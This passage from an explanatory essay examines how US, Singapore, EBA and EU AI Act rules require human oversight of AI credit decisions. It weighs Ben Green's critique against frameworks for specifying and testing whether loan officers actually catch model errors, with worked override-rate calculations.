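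SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a large US bank used the joinery's scoring model, SR 26-2 would cover the score but not a language model's written explanation of it. It also would not cover a language model that advised a cash manager on payments. The regulators say a bank's general risk management should guide its controls for such tools. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, one of the three regulators, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

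Singapore has taken a broader approach. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports in *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on October 7, 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Before the guidelines were final, Fintech News Singapore reported that they would also cover AI agents. Requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply a year later.

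The "oversight" due in 2027 seems to mean supervision by boards and senior managers. *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the November 2025 proposal by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls. If the final version kept that structure, the requirements most relevant to a loan officer would start in October 2028. The proposal listed testing as a separate control, so it is unclear whether institutions should test the human oversight itself.

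The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes rules for banks in the EU. Its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, says in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that people should check AI credit assessments at numerous points in the process, not just at the end. She also wants bankers to be able to explain to customers and regulators how AI reached an outcome. She made these remarks in an interview, and they are not binding rules.

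### A person, an explanation or proof?

| | Person | Explanation | Proof that overseers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained and supported, with the power to override or stop the system | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Oversight must be effective, but the Act gives no measure |
| US guidance | Independent experts who can get a model changed | One possible way to assess a model | Checks the model's output against outcomes, but not reviewers' decisions |
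| EBA officials | People check credit assessments at several points | Bankers must be able to explain outcomes | Not mentioned |

The EU has good reason to require that overseers have authority, because an officer who can't change a loan can't correct it. But formal authority may not be enough. The bankers and recruiters interviewed for the European Commission's discrimination experiment were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time per case or say that overseers need information the model lacks. Time and additional information may help explain why the Chinese loan officers' overrides turned out better than the bail judges'.

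Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, so an officer who was qualified when appointed may not stay qualified.

Article 14's requirement about automation bias covers relying too much on AI but not relying on it too little, which was the radiologists' mistake. Suppose a warning about automation bias makes loan officers more willing to override the model but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If the model is usually right, they could introduce more errors than they fix, as in the earlier example, even though they are more aware of automation bias.

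Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret a system's output correctly, which doesn't necessarily mean explaining each recommendation. A lender might do better to show officers a well-chosen category instead of a score. The EBA wants explanations for a different reason. A customer who is refused a loan may deserve to know why, even if the explanation doesn't help the officer catch mistakes. The same explanation may not serve both the customer and the officer.

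A stop button is more useful to a risk manager who sees default rates jump than to a loan officer with one unusual application. It works only if the lender has enough people to process applications without the model, and US car lenders had few underwriters to spare during the pandemic.

Adding more reviewers can help or hurt. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a lender borrowed this rule and followed its model only when two officers independently agreed with it. If each officer corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of right ones, the pair would correct 64% (1 − 0.6²) and wrongly override 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). With a model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases:

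| | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Two officers | 64 | 88 | 876 |

The second officer lowers accuracy. Having one could still be worthwhile if the errors they fix are much more harmful than the ones they introduce, for example when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. In practice the second officer's effect would probably be smaller, because two people reading the same file tend to make the same mistakes.

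The US guidance comes close to asking for proof when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment. It says that comparing results with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgment. Banks could apply the same idea to overrides. Proposal 8 on margin models goes further by asking clearing houses to review each use of discretion afterwards.

Proof also depends on records. The AI Act requires institutions to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An institution that kept them for only six months would delete the system's recommendation on a two-year loan long before learning whether the borrower repaid. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. But the logs won't necessarily show what the loan officer decided or why.

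### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often can't do what the rules expect of them, but having a human reviewer still makes a flawed system look acceptable, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails.

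Green wrote about governments, but the same could happen at a lender. Suppose its model marks down every firm with a seasonal dip in its bank balance. If officers review the model's recommendations, the lender can say that an officer checks every case instead of having to defend or fix the model. When a sound firm is refused, the file shows that an officer approved the refusal, even though the officer had only three minutes to review it.

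Some institutions may already treat oversight as a formality. An article from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. This claim is based on a practitioner's impression, not survey data.

The public's preference for human involvement makes the problem worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI in high-stakes decisions when a human is involved. They expect that person to consider individual circumstances, show empathy, explain the decision and perhaps change it. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the process feel more familiar. The German savings bank's customers similarly preferred advice that a banker had worked on.

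An institution can therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who does not improve its decisions. But some of what people hope for is valuable even if accuracy stays the same. The joinery's owner would probably rather explain the hotels' payment terms to a person than receive an automatic refusal. The owner's confidence is misplaced, however, if that person can't change the decision.

Oversight can work, and Green's evidence doesn't show otherwise. Workers at the child-welfare hotline caught many wrong scores, and the Chinese loan officers' overrides raised estimated profits. Green's objection is strongest against rules that would treat the hotline workers and the bail judges as equally good safeguards just because both could override.

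### Specifying and testing oversight

Many researchers who share these concerns would keep human oversight but define it better. In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" and recommends deciding first whether overseers are there to catch errors, make decisions easier to understand or give people a way to challenge them. Institutions can then train overseers and design their working conditions for that purpose.

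Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three levels of ambition. The lowest is taking over when the AI fails, the next is detecting its errors, and the highest is the person and the AI making better decisions together than either would alone. If a lender promises the third level but staffs only for the first, a regulator could identify the gap.

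Their framework also lists what overseers need. They must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, and circumstances must allow it. The list builds on the account by Langer and colleagues, which treats catching errors as a signal detection problem. If officers miss errors because the bank statements are on another screen, the lender should change the display. If they see the evidence but override too seldom, it should look at their instructions and incentives. A general requirement to be aware of automation bias doesn't distinguish between these cases.

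The researchers turned the framework into a template for documenting who monitors what, who may intervene and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They tested whether people could use the template but did not test whether overseers then caught more errors.

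Whether oversight works is hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough.

 That 2025 paper also expects that developing tests for compliance will be complex.

One reason is the time it would take to test officers. As calculated earlier, officers who correct 40% of the errors of a model that is right 99% of the time improve its accuracy only if they override fewer than about 0.4% of its right recommendations. To show with 95% confidence that they meet this limit, they would have to review about 750 right recommendations without overriding any. At 3.6 minutes each, that would take 45 hours.

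The test is easier to pass if the errors officers fix are bad loans that cost the lender $20,000 and the errors they introduce are refusals that cost it $3,000. The limit then rises to about 2.7%, and about 110 files without a wrong override would be enough. But Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not the lender's profits. A regulator applying it might give much more weight to wrongful refusals, especially discriminatory ones, so officers who pass the lender's test could fail the regulator's.

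Green and the researchers who would keep oversight both want evidence that it works. Green wants institutions to produce that evidence, and to justify using an algorithm at all, before they adopt one. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight isn't achievable. If testing shows that a lender's officers don't oversee a model effectively, the lender could give them more time or better information, or send them only the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Article 14 probably allows that last option, because it requires that overseers be able to override any recommendation but doesn't require them to review every one.
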